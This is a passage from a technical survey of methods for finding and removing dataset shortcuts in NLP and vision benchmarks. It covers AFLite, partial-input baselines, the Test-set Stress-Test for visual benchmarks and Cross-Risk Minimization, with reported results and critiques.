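| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 79.2% | 68.9% | 50.1% |

RoBERTa's accuracy also fell on MultiNLI, from 90.3% to 66.2%. The random subsets show that having less data explains only a small part of the drop on SNLI but a larger part on ImageNet.

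Le Bras and colleagues conclude from the lower scores after filtering that ordinary benchmark scores overestimate what models can do. Deleting the examples that models predict easily will lower their scores whether or not they were using a shortcut, so the result for a model given only the second sentence is better evidence. The second sentence alone can't show whether it follows from the first, so most of that model's original 72.0% must come from shortcuts, and filtering removed much of that advantage.

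### Training on the filtered data

If filtering removes shortcuts, a model trained on the remaining examples should do better on tests where those shortcuts fail. Le Bras and colleagues trained RoBERTa on a larger filtered version of SNLI (182,000 pairs) and tested it on other datasets without further training. The HANS rows cover three versions of the word-overlap shortcut. In the second version, the later sentence is an unbroken run of words from the earlier sentence, and in the third, it is a complete phrase from the earlier sentence.

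| Test | All 550,000 pairs | Random 182,000 | Filtered 182,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HANS, any word overlap | 88.4% | 56.6% | 94.1% |
| HANS, run of words | 28.2% | 19.6% | 46.3% |
| HANS, complete phrase | 21.7% | 13.8% | 38.5% |
| Questions needing world knowledge | 51.8% | 56.4% | 53.9% |
| Sentences with typing errors | 79.8% | 78.6% | 79.5% |

The gains on HANS are large, even compared with training on three times as much data, although the last HANS result varied by about 15 points between runs. These figures cover only the pairs where the overlap rule gives the wrong answer. The product of experts also did much better on those pairs but lost accuracy on the other half of HANS, and the figures here would not reveal a similar loss from filtering. On the remaining tests, training on the filtered data gave about the same results as training on the full data.

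With images, filtering with AFLite worked better than removing examples at random but much worse than removing none. EfficientNet-B7 scored 20.6% on ImageNet-A, a set of unusually difficult photographs, when trained on all of ImageNet. It scored 10.4% when trained on the part AFLite kept and 8.5% when trained on a random part of the same size.

AFLite gave almost no benefit in a later test on a different task. In *Getting Sick After Seeing a Doctor?*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained RoBERTa to work out the order of events in a text. They selected test examples that go against common patterns, such as the tendency for events to happen in the order the text mentions them. On these examples, AFLite lowered the average F1 score from 73.6 to 72.3 on one dataset and raised it from 31.8 to 32.7 on another.

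### Shortcut examples and easy examples

The main objection to AFLite is that an example may be predictable because it is easy rather than because it contains a shortcut. Two of the SNLI pairs it removed show the difference. In one, the first sentence says that a dog is catching a treat, the second says that the cat is not catching a treat, and the label is "contradiction". The label looks wrong, and the negation shortcut probably explains why the classifiers predicted it. In the other, a man in a green apron smiles behind a food stand, and the second sentence is "A man smiles." The words overlap, but the pair is also a valid example of entailment.

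People's accuracy on SNLI fell by about ten points after filtering, which suggests that many of the removed pairs were simply easier. Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that AFLite may delete genuinely easy examples.

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, argue that this kind of filtering can make a benchmark invalid. A reading test should cover every skill that reading requires, but filtering can remove a skill from the test because the filtering model already has it. A later model that lacks the skill would then lose no marks.

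They also warn that filtered tests reward models for being different from the filtering model, even if they are no better. Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 questions right and the filter removes all 900. A new model gets 850 of the original questions right, including 60 of the 100 that remain. The new model scores 60% on the filtered test and the old model scores zero, although the old model was better on the full set. AFLite is less extreme because it uses simple classifiers and a threshold, but it creates the same incentive.

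### The choice of filtering model

*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) measured how much AFLite's outcome depends on the model that supplies the features. It used 18 models in turn, with 45 million to 1.5 billion parameters, on SNLI, MultiNLI and two sets of multiple-choice questions about everyday situations.

Phang and colleagues filtered only the test data. They trained the simple classifiers on training examples, then used the same threshold to choose which test examples to remove. They trained all 18 models on the unfiltered training data and evaluated each one on every filtered test set. The results are averages over three training runs and three filtering runs.

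Filtering with a stronger model generally made the test harder for all the models tested. On MultiNLI, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model, a version of DeBERTa, none scored above 45% (guessing would give about 33%).

The models' ranking changed with the choice of filter, especially on SNLI and MultiNLI. Phang and colleagues point out that part of this is noise. When all the scores lie between 35% and 45%, a few answers can move a model several places.

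Nearly every pretrained model under test fell in the ranking when it was also used as the filter, often by several places, and none rose. Noise doesn't explain this pattern, and the figures from Le Bras and colleagues fit it. On filtered SNLI, RoBERTa led BERT by 9.6 points when BERT supplied the features, but by only 5.6 when RoBERTa did.

Filtering also tended to keep examples on which people disagree. Five people had labelled each SNLI and MultiNLI test example, and the stronger the filtering model, the lower their average agreement on the remaining examples. Such examples may be difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. In one SNLI pair that remained after filtering, the premise describes an older man speaking at a podium and the hypothesis is "A man giving a speech". The pair is labelled "neutral", though many readers would choose "entailment".

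Phang and colleagues do not reject filtering, but they recommend testing a wide range of models and not judging a dataset's difficulty by the performance of the model that filtered it. Combining several filtering models might make the result fairer, but they do not expect it to solve the problem of disputed labels. Examples with disputed labels could still be useful if models had to predict the distribution of people's answers instead of a single correct label.

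### The case for filtering

Sakaguchi and colleagues defend the filter on practical grounds. Benchmark creators can't make future models ignore a shortcut, but they can remove the examples it helps models answer, even without knowing what the shortcut is.

Their dataset, WinoGrande, tests whether a model can tell which of two people or things a sentence refers to. In one example, William can climb only beginners' walls while Jason climbs advanced ones, because "he" was very weak. The filter removed many sentences like this, where the negative word goes with the person described negatively. Sakaguchi and colleagues consider this a shortcut because a model can find the answer just by matching the tone. A filter based on individual words missed the pattern. But connecting weakness with easier walls is also common sense, so a shortcut can be hard to separate from the intended skill.

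The newest direct test, *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026), used a shortcut that is easier to measure. It studied TruthfulQA, a benchmark in which models choose between a true and a false answer. The word "no" appears in 195 of the 790 true answers but only 49 of the false ones. A simple classifier given six such surface features, but not the question, had an AUC of 0.715, where 0.5 is chance.

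| Subset of 476 answer pairs | AUC from surface features | Rank correlation with the full benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.715 | 0.945 |
| AFLite | 0.603 | 0.951 |
| Filter aimed at the six features | 0.528 | 0.915 |

AFLite removed about half of the classifier's advantage over chance without using a list of features to target. The targeted filter removed more, but the comparison favours it because the six features it targets are also used to judge the result.

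AFLite changed the ranking of 14 models no more than removing pairs at random did. The conditions were milder than in the study by Phang and colleagues, because 60% of the pairs remained and the 14 models did not include the one that supplied the features.

Other recent filters also preserve rankings. *MMGist* (2026) cut a pool of questions about images and other media from 23,250 to 7,262. The average score fell by 20.3 points, but the rank correlation across 27 models was 0.98. Test-set Stress-Test adapts AFLite's loop to visual benchmarks, using a model given only the text.

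The filter in *Improving Model Evaluation using SMART Filtering of Benchmark Datasets* (2024) depends less on any single model, because it removes a question as too easy only if seven models from different organisations all answer it correctly with a probability above 0.8. On three benchmarks, filtering hardly changed the ranking of 29 models. This is partly guaranteed, because removing a question that all seven models get right can't change how those seven rank against one another. The filter keeps a random 10% of the easy questions so that the test can still reveal if a future model fails on them. This partly answers Bowman and Dahl's objection, but wrongly labelled questions may still make up a larger share of what remains.

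## Test-set Stress-Test: checking visual benchmarks with a text-only model

AFLite's classifiers use the whole example, so an example they predict reliably may contain a shortcut or may just be easy. The two are easier to tell apart if the model isn't given the part of the input that the task is about. If a model correctly answers a question about a picture without being given the picture, it must have used something else, such as the wording of the question, or guessed correctly by chance. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, use this idea to check visual benchmarks. Their method, the Test-set Stress-Test, trains a text-only model on part of a benchmark's questions and answers and measures how well it answers the rest. It builds on about ten years of simpler audits with partial-input models.

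### Hypothesis-only classifiers

In natural language inference, a model that sees the second sentence (the hypothesis) but not the first (the premise) should do no better than guessing. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the words and word pairs in the hypotheses. It was right on 67.0% of the SNLI test set and on 53.9% and 52.3% of the two MultiNLI test sets. Always choosing the most common label would be right on about 35%.

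The clues came from the habits of the crowd workers who wrote the hypotheses. To write a sentence that follows from the premise, they often replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal". They added a cause or purpose for a neutral sentence, and used a negation or an activity like sleeping, which rules out most other activities, for a contradiction. "Cat" is also a sign of contradiction in SNLI, probably because many of the photographs behind the dataset show dogs. Some of these habits may come from the annotation guidelines, which gave "There are animals outdoors" as the example of entailment. "Animal" and "outdoors" are among the strongest signs of entailment in the data.

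Gururangan and colleagues then split each test set into Easy examples, which the hypothesis-only classifier (a partial-input model) gets right, and Hard examples, which it gets wrong. The table shows the accuracy of the best of three ordinary models, which were given both sentences.

| Test set | All | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 86.5% | 93.4% | 72.7% |
| MultiNLI, same genres as training | 77.0% | 87.6% | 64.1% |
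| MultiNLI, other genres | 76.5% | 86.8% | 64.4% |

The gaps of 20 points or more suggest that the ordinary models relied on the same clues, although some Hard examples may be hard for other reasons.

Gururangan and colleagues warn against deleting the Easy examples. Removing every contradiction containing "no", for example, would leave the word mostly in neutral and entailed pairs, which would create a new shortcut. Deleting the Easy examples would also remove useful ones, such as those that teach a model that a dog is an animal. They suggest balancing the clues across the labels instead.

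Replacing crowd workers with language models doesn't solve the problem. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that hypothesis-only classifiers also do well on pairs written by language models. A classifier trained on one language model's sentences did better on another model's sentences than on sentences written by people, so the models' writing may share some patterns.

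### Questions about unseen images

*VQA* (2015), which introduced a large set of questions about photographs, included a similar check. A network given only the question was right 50.39% of the time, compared with 57.75% for a network also given the photograph. People answering without the photograph were right 40.81% of the time. People have far more general knowledge than the network, so its advantage probably came from training on other questions in the dataset and learning which answers are common there.

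Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016), in *Making the V in VQA Matter*, list some of these patterns. "2" is the right answer to 39% of the questions that begin with "How many", and answering "yes" to every question that begins with "Do you see a" gives an accuracy of 87%. Annotators wrote their questions while looking at the photograph, so they seldom asked about things that weren't in it. Goyal and colleagues had workers find a second, similar photograph for which the same question has a different answer. A model that sees only the question must get at least one of the two wrong. But the workers found no suitable photograph for 22% of the questions, and the accuracy of a question-only model fell only from 48.21% to 43.01%.

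Large language models have learned enough from other text to attempt a visual benchmark without training on it. In a blind test, researchers leave out the images and count the correct answers. In *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024), Gemini Pro correctly answered 42.9% of the questions in MMMU, a benchmark of college-level questions from 30 subjects, without seeing the images. Five newer models tested for *MMGist* reached 51.2%.

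The result of a blind test depends on the instructions. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) found that models often describe an image they never received and then answer based on that description. GPT-5.1 got more questions right this way than when told that the image was missing and asked for its best guess.

Asadi and colleagues also trained a small text-only model on 100,000 questions about chest X-rays, without the images. On held-out questions from the same benchmark, it did better than much larger models that saw the images, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. A blind test of an untrained model would not have shown how much of this benchmark a model can learn to answer from text. But this benchmark has a large training set, whereas most newer visual benchmarks have only test questions.

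### Scoring each question with a model trained on the others

Brown and colleagues therefore train on the test set itself:

1. Divide the test questions at random into five parts, called folds.
2. Fine-tune Qwen2-7B, a text-only language model with 7 billion parameters, on four of the folds. It sees the questions, any answer options and the correct answers, but no images.
3. Score its answers to the questions in the fifth fold.
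4. Repeat with a new copy of the model until every fold has served as the held-out one.

This gives every question *x* a held-out score, *s*(*x*). For multiple-choice questions, it is the probability the model gives to the correct option. For questions with a numerical answer, it is the mean relative accuracy, which is the fraction of ten error margins, from 5% to 50% in steps of 5 points, that the answer falls within. If a shelf is 100 cm wide, an answer of 118 cm is off by 18%, which is within seven of the ten margins, so it scores 0.7. The benchmark's score is the average of *s*(*x*) over all questions.

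A high score can come from what the model learned from the other folds or from what it already knew. To separate the two, Brown and colleagues also score the same model before fine-tuning and take the difference:

$$\Delta s(x)=s(x)-s_{\text{untrained}}(x)$$

A language model may know roughly how tall refrigerators are, so it can do well on a question about their height before any fine-tuning, and fine-tuning will make little difference. It is unlikely to know which answers are most common in a particular benchmark, so fine-tuning will make a large difference on a question it can answer only with that information.

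The whole procedure takes about 36 minutes on one graphics processor for a benchmark with 5,130 questions.

### Results on five benchmarks

The October 2026 revision of the paper compares five benchmarks. VSI-Bench has questions about the distances, sizes, directions and numbers of objects in videos of indoor scenes, and CV-Bench has similar questions about single images. Most questions in both come from templates. VideoMME covers many kinds of video. MMStar serves as a control because its makers excluded any question that more than two of eight language models answered without the image, then selected the final 1,500 by hand.

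| Benchmark | Qwen2-7B, untrained | Qwen2-7B, trained on the other folds | Difference | GPT-4o without images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 | – |
| VSI-Bench, multiple choice only | 25.5 | 39.1 | +13.6 | 34.0 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 | 44.8 |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 | 46.6 |
| MMMU, multiple choice only | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 | 52.3 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 | – |

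The GPT-4o column gives ordinary accuracy on multiple-choice questions, so its figures are not directly comparable with the others.

The large gains are on the two benchmarks built from templates, and some of the patterns behind them are simple. In VSI-Bench, the answer to more than half of the counting questions is "2". *ReVSI* (2026), an independent check of the benchmark, reports a share of 53% and calculates that always answering "2" would score 62%, because this also earns partial credit when the true number is three. In the CV-Bench questions about which of two objects is closer to the camera, books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 questions that include them, and a bookcase is the closer object in none of the 42 that include one.

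On MMMU, fine-tuning hardly helped, although GPT-4o correctly answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions without the images. GPT-4o's success therefore seems to come mostly from knowledge it already had. This explanation fits the finding that scores without images rise with language model size on MMMU but stay flat on VSI-Bench.

In a blind test, the untrained model scored about 25 on both MMStar and the multiple-choice part of VSI-Bench, roughly the level of random guessing, so that test would not have distinguished the two. After training on the other folds, the model gained 13.6 points on VSI-Bench but only 5.4 on MMStar.

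Small differences between benchmarks mean little, because the gains depend on details of the scoring and vary between runs. When Brown and colleagues measured accuracy instead of probability, the gain on MMMU rose from −0.7 to 5.4 points, about the same as on MMStar. The gain on CV-Bench varied between about 13 and 18 points when they repeated the procedure.

A model can also learn these patterns without seeing the test set. Brown and colleagues used the VSI-Bench templates to make 10,000 questions about other scenes and fine-tuned the video model LLaVA-Video-7B on them. Its VSI-Bench score rose by 20.4 points with the videos and by 18.8 points without them. Its final score without the videos was 44.7, close to the 42.7 in the table, so most of what the text-only model learned from the test set probably comes from how the questions were generated rather than from quirks of this particular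 selection.

### A random forest as a quicker check

A second version of the test replaces the language model with a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees. It trains in seconds and shows which features its predictions depend on, but someone has to design the features for each benchmark.

For VSI-Bench questions about an object's size, the forest relies almost entirely on the average size of that kind of object in the other folds, which accounts for 97% of total feature importance. The forest scores 61.4 on these questions, compared with 29.9 for always giving the most common answer. Dishwashers average 90.4 cm with a standard deviation of only 3.4 cm, so their average size is nearly always a good answer. Ceiling lights average 71.8 cm with a standard deviation of 55.8 cm, so estimating the size of one requires visual input. A benchmark designer could drop dishwashers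 or find more of them with unusual sizes.

Most of the features are statistics of the correct answers, which a model being tested is not given. Brown and colleagues therefore treat the forest's scores as a tool for designers, not as a measure of what a blind model can do. The statistics must come only from the training folds, since a feature that depends on a held-out question's answer would reveal that answer. Brown and colleagues excluded several features for this reason. They suggest checking for the problem by shuffling the answers in the held-out fold, which should not change any of that fold's features.

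### Removing the predictable questions

Iterative Bias Pruning removes the highest-scoring questions in batches and recalculates the scores after each batch. It follows AFLite's loop, but its scoring model is given only the text.

Brown and colleagues also hand-built a smaller version of VSI-Bench, called VSI-Bench-Debiased. They wrote separate filters for each type of question, based on answer statistics such as how close an object's size is to the average for its kind. The filters removed 2,768 of the 5,130 questions, or 54%. The blind score of the fine-tuned LLaVA-Video-7B fell from 44.7 to 32.0, while its score with the videos fell from 57.1 to 48.7.

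The filters target questions that a blind model can answer, so a comparison with random removal is more informative. This comparison uses the gap between a model's scores with and without the videos. For the fine-tuned model, the gap was 12.4 points on the full benchmark.

| Method of removal | Share removed | Gap | Gap after removing as many at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic, ranking all questions of the same answer format together | 19.5% | 12.4 | 12.2 |
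| Automatic, same share of every question type | 54% | 14.1 | 12.2 |
| Automatic, same number per type as the hand-written filters | 54% | 14.5 and 14.7 (two runs) | 12.4 |
| Hand-written filters | 54% | 16.7 | 12.4 |

Automatic pruning widened the gap only when it was applied within each question type, and then by about half as much as the hand-written filters did.

The effect also depends on the model. With the hand-filtered set, the gap widened by 6.8 points for Cambrian-S, a model specialised in spatial questions, and by 4.3 for the fine-tuned LLaVA-Video-7B. For five other models, the change was between −0.5 and +2.2 points. The two models with the largest changes also had by far the highest blind scores on the original benchmark, as one would expect if they had learned its patterns.

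Brown and colleagues also pruned MMMU, where there should be little to remove. When they deleted the 100 questions with the largest Δ*s*(*x*), the gap for LLaVA-OneVision-7B rose from 6.7 to 7.5 points, which is within the range of 4.62 to 8.75 from 1,000 random removals of the same size. This is a weak control, as they acknowledge, because the same model's gap also barely changed on VSI-Bench-Debiased.

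Pruning also changed the mix of questions. The hand-written filters removed 85.7% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2.3% of the easy ones. Easy questions rose from 22% to 55% of all relative-direction questions. *ReTAC* (2026) gives the benchmark's eight tasks equal weight when averaging their scores. This corrects for changes in the balance between tasks, but not for changes in the mix of difficulty levels within a task, unless those levels are also averaged separately.

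A model's score on the filtered set is hard to interpret without its blind score, which is its score without the visual input. *Ouroboros-Spatial* (2026) reports that its two models scored only 6.3 points lower on VSI-Bench-Debiased than on the original, and takes this as a sign of real spatial understanding. But the fine-tuned LLaVA-Video-7B fell by only 8.4 points, even though it scored 44.7 on the original without seeing the videos.

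*ReVSI* rewrites the questions instead of pruning them. It adds objects that occur only once and questions that count two kinds of object together, and leaves out objects whose size hardly varies. Always giving the most common answer to the counting questions now scores 52.2, down from 62.1. VST-7B-SFT, a specialised model, beat the model it was built from by 32.6 points on VSI-Bench, but by 13.8 points on the rewritten benchmark. *ReVSI* also corrects many wrong answers in the original, so the smaller lead isn't due to the removal of shortcuts alone.

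### What a high score does not prove

A question can have a high *s*(*x*) and still be good. Suppose the text-only model answered "2" to every counting question. Every question whose answer is two would get a full score, even if answering it required watching the whole video carefully to avoid counting the same chair twice. These questions are shortcut-aligned, in the terms used for other datasets, but nothing is wrong with them individually. If a designer removed them all, "2" would always be wrong, and a model could learn never to choose it. Brown and colleagues note that pruning can create new patterns of this kind, but they did not rerun their test on the filtered set.

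Some correct answers are lucky guesses. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), GPT-6 Astra attempted 522 visual tasks three times each without the images. It passed 67 at least once but only 4 on all three attempts. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues, 2026) reports that on 20.2% of MMStar questions, three models were together no more accurate with the image than without it. On more than half of these questions, all three models were wrong both with and without the image. When the no-image results were shuffled between questions, the figure was still 17.0%, so chance could explain all but about three percentage points of the 20.2%.

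Filters that don't account for lucky guesses can remove far too many questions. Asadi and colleagues deleted every question that at least one of three models answered correctly without the image, which cut the MMMU-Pro benchmark from 1,730 questions to 428. Three models guessing independently among four options would remove about 58% of the questions. For multiple-choice questions, *s*(*x*) is a probability, so it is less sensitive to luck than a single answer, but each score comes from only one training run.

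A high score also doesn't show that the models tested on the benchmark use the pattern. Researchers usually check this with new examples that break the pattern, according to *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026). *ReVSI* includes such a test for counting. It removes every frame that shows the object to be counted, so the correct answer is always zero. People were right every time and GPT-5.2 was right 74.0% of the time, but none of the six models fine-tuned for spatial questions exceeded 8.1%. They may have learned from similar training questions that the answer is never zero. InternVL3.5, which had no such fine-tuning, consistently answered "2" even when the video was completely black.

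Questions that share a scene can raise the scores too. VSI-Bench asks several questions about each video, and a random split often puts some of them in the training folds and others in the held-out fold. The model may then learn something about that room. When Brown and colleagues kept all questions about a scene in the same fold, the random forest's score fell from 43.0 to 38.8, mostly because of questions about the order in which objects appear. The language model's gain fell only from 17.9 to 17.0 points, so that gain depended little on shared scenes. Brown and colleagues recommend reporting results from both kinds of split.

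### Why a low score is only a lower bound

A more capable model, or one with better training settings, might find patterns that Qwen2-7B missed. Qwen2-7B's score on the benchmark is therefore a lower bound on what a model could learn from the same text and answers.

Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) showed in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* that some shortcuts cannot be detected by any partial-input model. They added a code word to each sentence in SNLI pairs so that the two words together always revealed the label, but either word alone predicted it no better than chance.

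There was a similar effect in the original data. A classifier that saw only the hypothesis was right on 70.1% of SNLI examples, and adding the last noun of the premise raised this to 74.6%. The extra word thus let the classifier solve about 15% of the examples that had counted as hard. In one of them, the hypothesis is that a young boy is crying and the extra word is "camera". A camera has no logical connection with crying, but in similar training pairs, people near a camera were often smiling. Just as the hypothesis-only classifier missed this shortcut because it depends on the premise, a text-only model can't detect a shortcut that depends on the image, such as a typical background.

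The list of suspicious questions also depends heavily on the model that produces it. The language model selected 200 VSI-Bench questions for removal and the random forest selected 1,000. The two selections shared 68 questions, compared with about 39 expected for random selections of those sizes. Part of the difference may arise because the language model ranked questions by Δ*s*(*x*) and the forest by *s*(*x*). But when Brown and colleagues replaced Qwen2-7B with LLaMA-3-8B and kept the same ranking rule, the two lists of the 1,000 most suspicious questions overlapped by only 59.7%.

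## Cross-Risk Minimization: twin networks that copy each other's mistakes

The Test-set Stress-Test scores every question with a model that did not train on it. *Discovering Environments with XRM* (Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2024) uses the same precaution to find counterexamples in training data. Its method, Cross-Risk Minimization (XRM), is meant to work without group labels at any stage, whereas Just Train Twice and Learning from Failure need them for choosing settings.

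### Training the twins

XRM trains two networks, the twins, at the same time:

1. Assign each training example at random to one of the twins, so that each trains on about half of the data.
2. Run both twins on every example. The twin that does not train on an example gives its held-out prediction.
3. Update each twin on its own half, with every class counting equally in the loss.
4. Replace some of the training labels with the held-out predictions.
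5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until training converges.

In step 4, suppose there are *K* classes and the held-out twin gives its preferred class a probability of *p*. That class becomes the example's new label with probability

$$\left(p-\frac{1}{K}\right)\cdot\frac{K}{K-1}$$

With two classes, *p* = 0.9 gives (0.9 − 0.5) × 2 = 0.8, and *p* = 0.5 gives 0. Subtracting 1/*K* keeps label changes rare at the start, when the twins' predictions are close to random and their mistakes are unrelated to a shortcut. The current label stays the same if the held-out twin predicts it.

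XRM makes this draw at every update, so even a moderately confident mistake soon changes the label. With two classes and *p* fixed at 0.6, the chance of a change is 20% per update and about 89% over ten updates. The label can also change back if the held-out twin later predicts the original.

Suppose a waterbird on land is in the first twin's half. Most birds on land in the second twin's half are landbirds, so the second twin predicts "landbird" with high confidence, and the label probably changes to "landbird". The first twin then trains on an image that fits the background rule. It relies on the background a little more, makes more confident mistakes of this kind on the second twin's half, and so changes more labels there. Pezeshki and colleagues call this an echo chamber. In XRM, a relabelled counterexample trains the twin to use the shortcut, whereas the special loss in Learning from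 Failure only reduces a counterexample's influence on the biased network.

Because the twins copy each other's mistakes, they reinforce whatever they learn first. XRM therefore fails on versions of Colored MNIST where colour, the easier feature to learn, is the one the model is meant to use.

Held-out predictions would not be enough without the label changes, because an ordinary network correctly classifies more than half of the Waterbirds group it does worst on, even when it has not seen the images.

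### From mistakes to groups

After training, XRM flags an example if either twin's prediction differs from the original label. The original labels therefore have to be saved before training. (The sample code printed with the paper overwrites them.)

An ordinary twin would memorise its own half of the training data, so for training examples the rule would depend almost entirely on the held-out twin. In XRM, the twin that trains on a counterexample often learns the changed label, so it tends to make the same mistake as the held-out twin. On Waterbirds, the twins' predictions nearly always agreed.

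The same rule works on validation examples, which neither twin trained on. The rule splits each class into a flagged and an unflagged group. Group DRO can train the main model on the training groups as if people had labelled them, and worst-group accuracy on the validation groups can guide the choice of settings.

Without group labels, the usual fallback is to tune for worst-class accuracy. *Gradient Extrapolation for Debiased Representation Learning* (2025) reports that its method lost much more accuracy on CelebA than on Waterbirds when tuned this way. Most blond people in the CelebA validation set are women, so a model can do well on the blond class while failing on blond men. Discovered groups should expose that failure if they separate blond men from blond women.

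### Choosing the twins by counting changed labels

Pezeshki and colleagues try ten random combinations of the twins' own settings, such as the learning rate, and keep the combination that ends training with the most changed labels. Each changed label reflects a confident mistake on a held-out example, so a high count should mean that the twins rely heavily on the shortcut.

On Waterbirds, the share of changed labels correlated strongly with the main model's worst-group accuracy. Among the tested combinations of learning rate and penalty on large weights, the one with the most changed labels led to a worst-group accuracy of 87.3%, and some very different combinations did nearly as well. The method therefore seems less sensitive to its settings than Just Train Twice, which worked well only within a narrow range of stopping points.

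However, the count includes confident mistakes of any kind. Pezeshki and colleagues discard the rare runs in which the twins misclassify every example of a class, but a milder version of this failure would be harder to notice. The count could also favour the wrong shortcut. If one shortcut predicts 95% of the labels and another 80%, twins that rely on the second would change about four times as many labels, and would be selected even if the main model was more likely to rely on the first.

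### Results with human and discovered groups

The table shows the worst-group accuracy of group DRO, averaged over ten runs. The first column treats each class as a group, and the others use groups from human labels or from XRM. The final test always uses the groups from human labels. The averages are calculated from the rows above them.

| Dataset | Classes only | Human groups | Discovered groups |
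|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 67.3% | 86.5% | 88.1% |
| CelebA | 68.4% | 88.3% | 89.1% |
| MultiNLI | 68.6% | 73.4% | 72.1% |
| CivilComments | 66.6% | 73.8% | 72.2% |
| Average | 67.7% | 80.5% | 80.4% |

With group DRO, the discovered groups are about as useful as the human ones. On six of the study's seven datasets, the averages are 79.5% for discovered groups and 80.1% for human ones. Adding the seventh, a version of Colored MNIST, changes the averages to 78.1% and 70.1%, so the discovered groups' overall advantage comes entirely from that dataset. Its human groups are the two collections the images came from, and colour predicts the label in both, so these groups don't separate the counterexamples.

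Discovered groups worked less well when the main model was trained in other ways. When Pezeshki and colleagues discarded data until all groups were the same size, worst-group accuracy on CivilComments was only 44.6%, compared with 71.1% for human groups and 65.4% for classes alone. On Waterbirds it was 77.7%, compared with 87.1% for human groups. They don't explain the CivilComments result, which is too far below the others to be noise between runs. A small or badly chosen group may have made this procedure discard too much useful data. The 2023 version of the paper reported 72.9% for the same combination, so the result evidently depends on details of the set-up.

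Standard training is a cleaner test of whether discovered groups can replace human labels for tuning, because it uses the groups only for that. On MultiNLI, tuning with human groups instead of classes raised worst-group accuracy from 67.9% to 72.0%, while discovered groups raised it only to 69.1%. On CivilComments, human groups raised it from 67.2% to 74.0%, but discovered groups lowered it to 64.7%, a figure that varied by about ten points between runs. On CelebA, discovered groups did slightly better than human ones (58.6% against 55.1%), and on Waterbirds the choice made no difference. Discovered groups were thus a poor substitute on the two text datasets, even though group DRO did well with them on both.

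### Other methods tuned without group labels

Pezeshki and colleagues also compare XRM with earlier methods. One is bias amplification (BAM), which gives each training example an extra adjustable variable to help the auxiliary model learn the shortcut quickly. These are average worst-group accuracies over the same four datasets:

| Method | Tuned with group labels | Tuned without group labels |
|---|---|---|
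| Standard training | 66.9% | 63.9% |
| Learning from Failure | 68.9% | 56.9% |
| Just Train Twice | 76.2% | 58.9% |
| Automatic Feature Reweighting | 78.6% | – |
| Bias amplification | – | 79.8% |
| XRM, then group DRO | – | 80.4% |

Without group labels, Just Train Twice loses 17 points and Learning from Failure loses 12, which leaves both below standard training. In the paper's table, bias amplification is only 0.6 points behind XRM, although the text describes Just Train Twice as the second-best method in this setting. Bias amplification does better than XRM on Waterbirds and CivilComments and worse on CelebA and MultiNLI.

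The figures for the rival methods come from earlier publications rather than one controlled experiment. For example, the table lists Just Train Twice at 64.3% on CivilComments with group-labelled tuning, whereas Liu and colleagues reported 69.3%.

XRM also runs quickly, taking about ten minutes on Waterbirds with one GPU. Learning to Split, which searches for the division of the data on which a model generalises worst, took about 20 hours on the same hardware.

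Later comparisons still often use group labels for tuning. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) uses them to select the final model for every method, including methods designed to work without group labels, to keep the comparison fair. Shen, Lin and Wang (2026), in *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization*, train a network to predict the groups, but guide it with a group-labelled validation set.

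*Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) also tunes Just Train Twice with group labels, but it includes GEORGE, an older method that doesn't need them. GEORGE clusters the internal features of a normally trained network, trains group DRO on the clusters, and selects the model with the best accuracy on its worst validation cluster.

### What the discovered groups contain

Pezeshki and colleagues don't report precision or recall for the flagged examples. On Waterbirds, they show that nearly all the label changes occurred in the two smallest groups, landbirds on water and waterbirds on land. In one of the two classes, XRM flagged no aligned images. It is unclear which class, because the paper's introduction swaps the names of the waterbird and landbird groups.

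This is much cleaner than the error set of Just Train Twice, more than half of which was waterbirds on water. Giving both classes equal weight in the twins' loss probably helps. Some of the twins' bias may also come from their limited capacity, since in the image benchmarks each twin is only a linear layer trained on top of a frozen pretrained network. However, the 2023 version recommends giving the twins the same architecture as the main model, so that the groups reflect the main model's particular weaknesses.

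The clearest evidence that XRM learns the shortcut comes from the Dominoes dataset. The top half of each image shows a handwritten 0 or 1, which matches the label 99% of the time in training. The bottom half shows the object to be classified, such as a coat or a dress. When Pezeshki and colleagues blanked out the digit, the XRM model's output barely varied between images, so it had relied almost entirely on the digit. A normally trained network still responded partly to the clothing. Group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 86.68% with the groups XRM discovered and 85.28% with the true groups, while standard training reached 50.74%.

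The groups can also be useful without matching any human category. PACS contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven kinds of subject. In one run without the photographs, XRM put 96.6% of the paintings of houses in one group and all the sketches of houses in the other, but it put every image of a dog in the same group. Pezeshki and colleagues used the groups to train models to produce similar internal features across groups, each time leaving out one style and testing on it. Accuracy on the worst style was 77.30% with XRM's groups, 77.70% with human labels, 72.55% with standard training and 71.60% with random groups.

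The control with random groups shows that the gain doesn't come from the training method alone. But like the swap experiment with Just Train Twice, it provides little evidence about whether the individual flags are correct.

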